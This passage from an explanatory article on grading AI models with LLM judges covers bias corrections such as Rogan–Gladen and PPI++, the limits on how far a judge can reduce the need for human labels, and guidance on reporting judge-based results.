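The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the Rogan–Gladen correction nearly tripled that lead, with a 95% confidence interval from −49 to −19 points. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

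In mathematics, the judge's J values were higher, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, again with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Checking J for each model is therefore useful, but even when the values show no clear difference, a shared correction can still put the wrong model ahead if the two are nearly tied.

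### How many labels can a judge save?

PPI++ makes the reviewer's 200 labels in our example worth about 380, so the developer needs roughly half as many labels for the same precision. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that this is close to the most that a developer can expect when evaluating the strongest models. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the most that each human label can be worth is:

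1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example ρ² is 0.48, so the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.9. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half of the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

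The saving is often smaller. If the model improves until 95% of its answers are correct and the judge's error rates don't change, ρ² falls to 0.23, and 200 labels are worth only about 260. High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that accepted 95% of this model's answers at random would agree with the truth about 90% of the time, but its verdicts would be useless.

In experiments with yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the value of a label stayed below two except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It also stayed below two on MT-Bench. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the value somewhat, but not above two for the strongest models.

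The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each expert label could be worth up to four. Crowd workers are subject to the same limit as LLMs, so their ratings can't replace many expert labels if the model is more accurate than they are.

### What to report

Fiedler's guidance for reporting judge-based results has seven points. A report should give:

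- whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by which method;
- whether the aim is to measure one model or compare several;
- how many verified answers the correction used, and whether the models shared them;
- confidence intervals, with an explanation of which kinds of chance variation they cover;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J;
- for a comparison, the difference in J between the models;
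- a weaker claim if J is low or differs a lot between models.

Choosing whichever method gives the most favourable result is not an acceptable response to a low J.

The most useful thing to add to a report on flagged cases is the original table with all four cells. The FDA also asks for this table and recommends keeping it separate from the results of any recheck. It reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reliable standard. If a developer has compared the judge only with ordinary users, the report should call the results "agreement".

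A developer in our example might write: "Raters endorsed 1,400 of 10,000 answers that the judge rejected. A subject expert checked a random 200 of these without seeing either verdict. The judge was wrong about 103 (51.5%, 95% confidence interval 45–58%)." A reader could then estimate that the judge wrongly rejected roughly 620 to 820 answers that raters endorsed, and decide whether that is too many.
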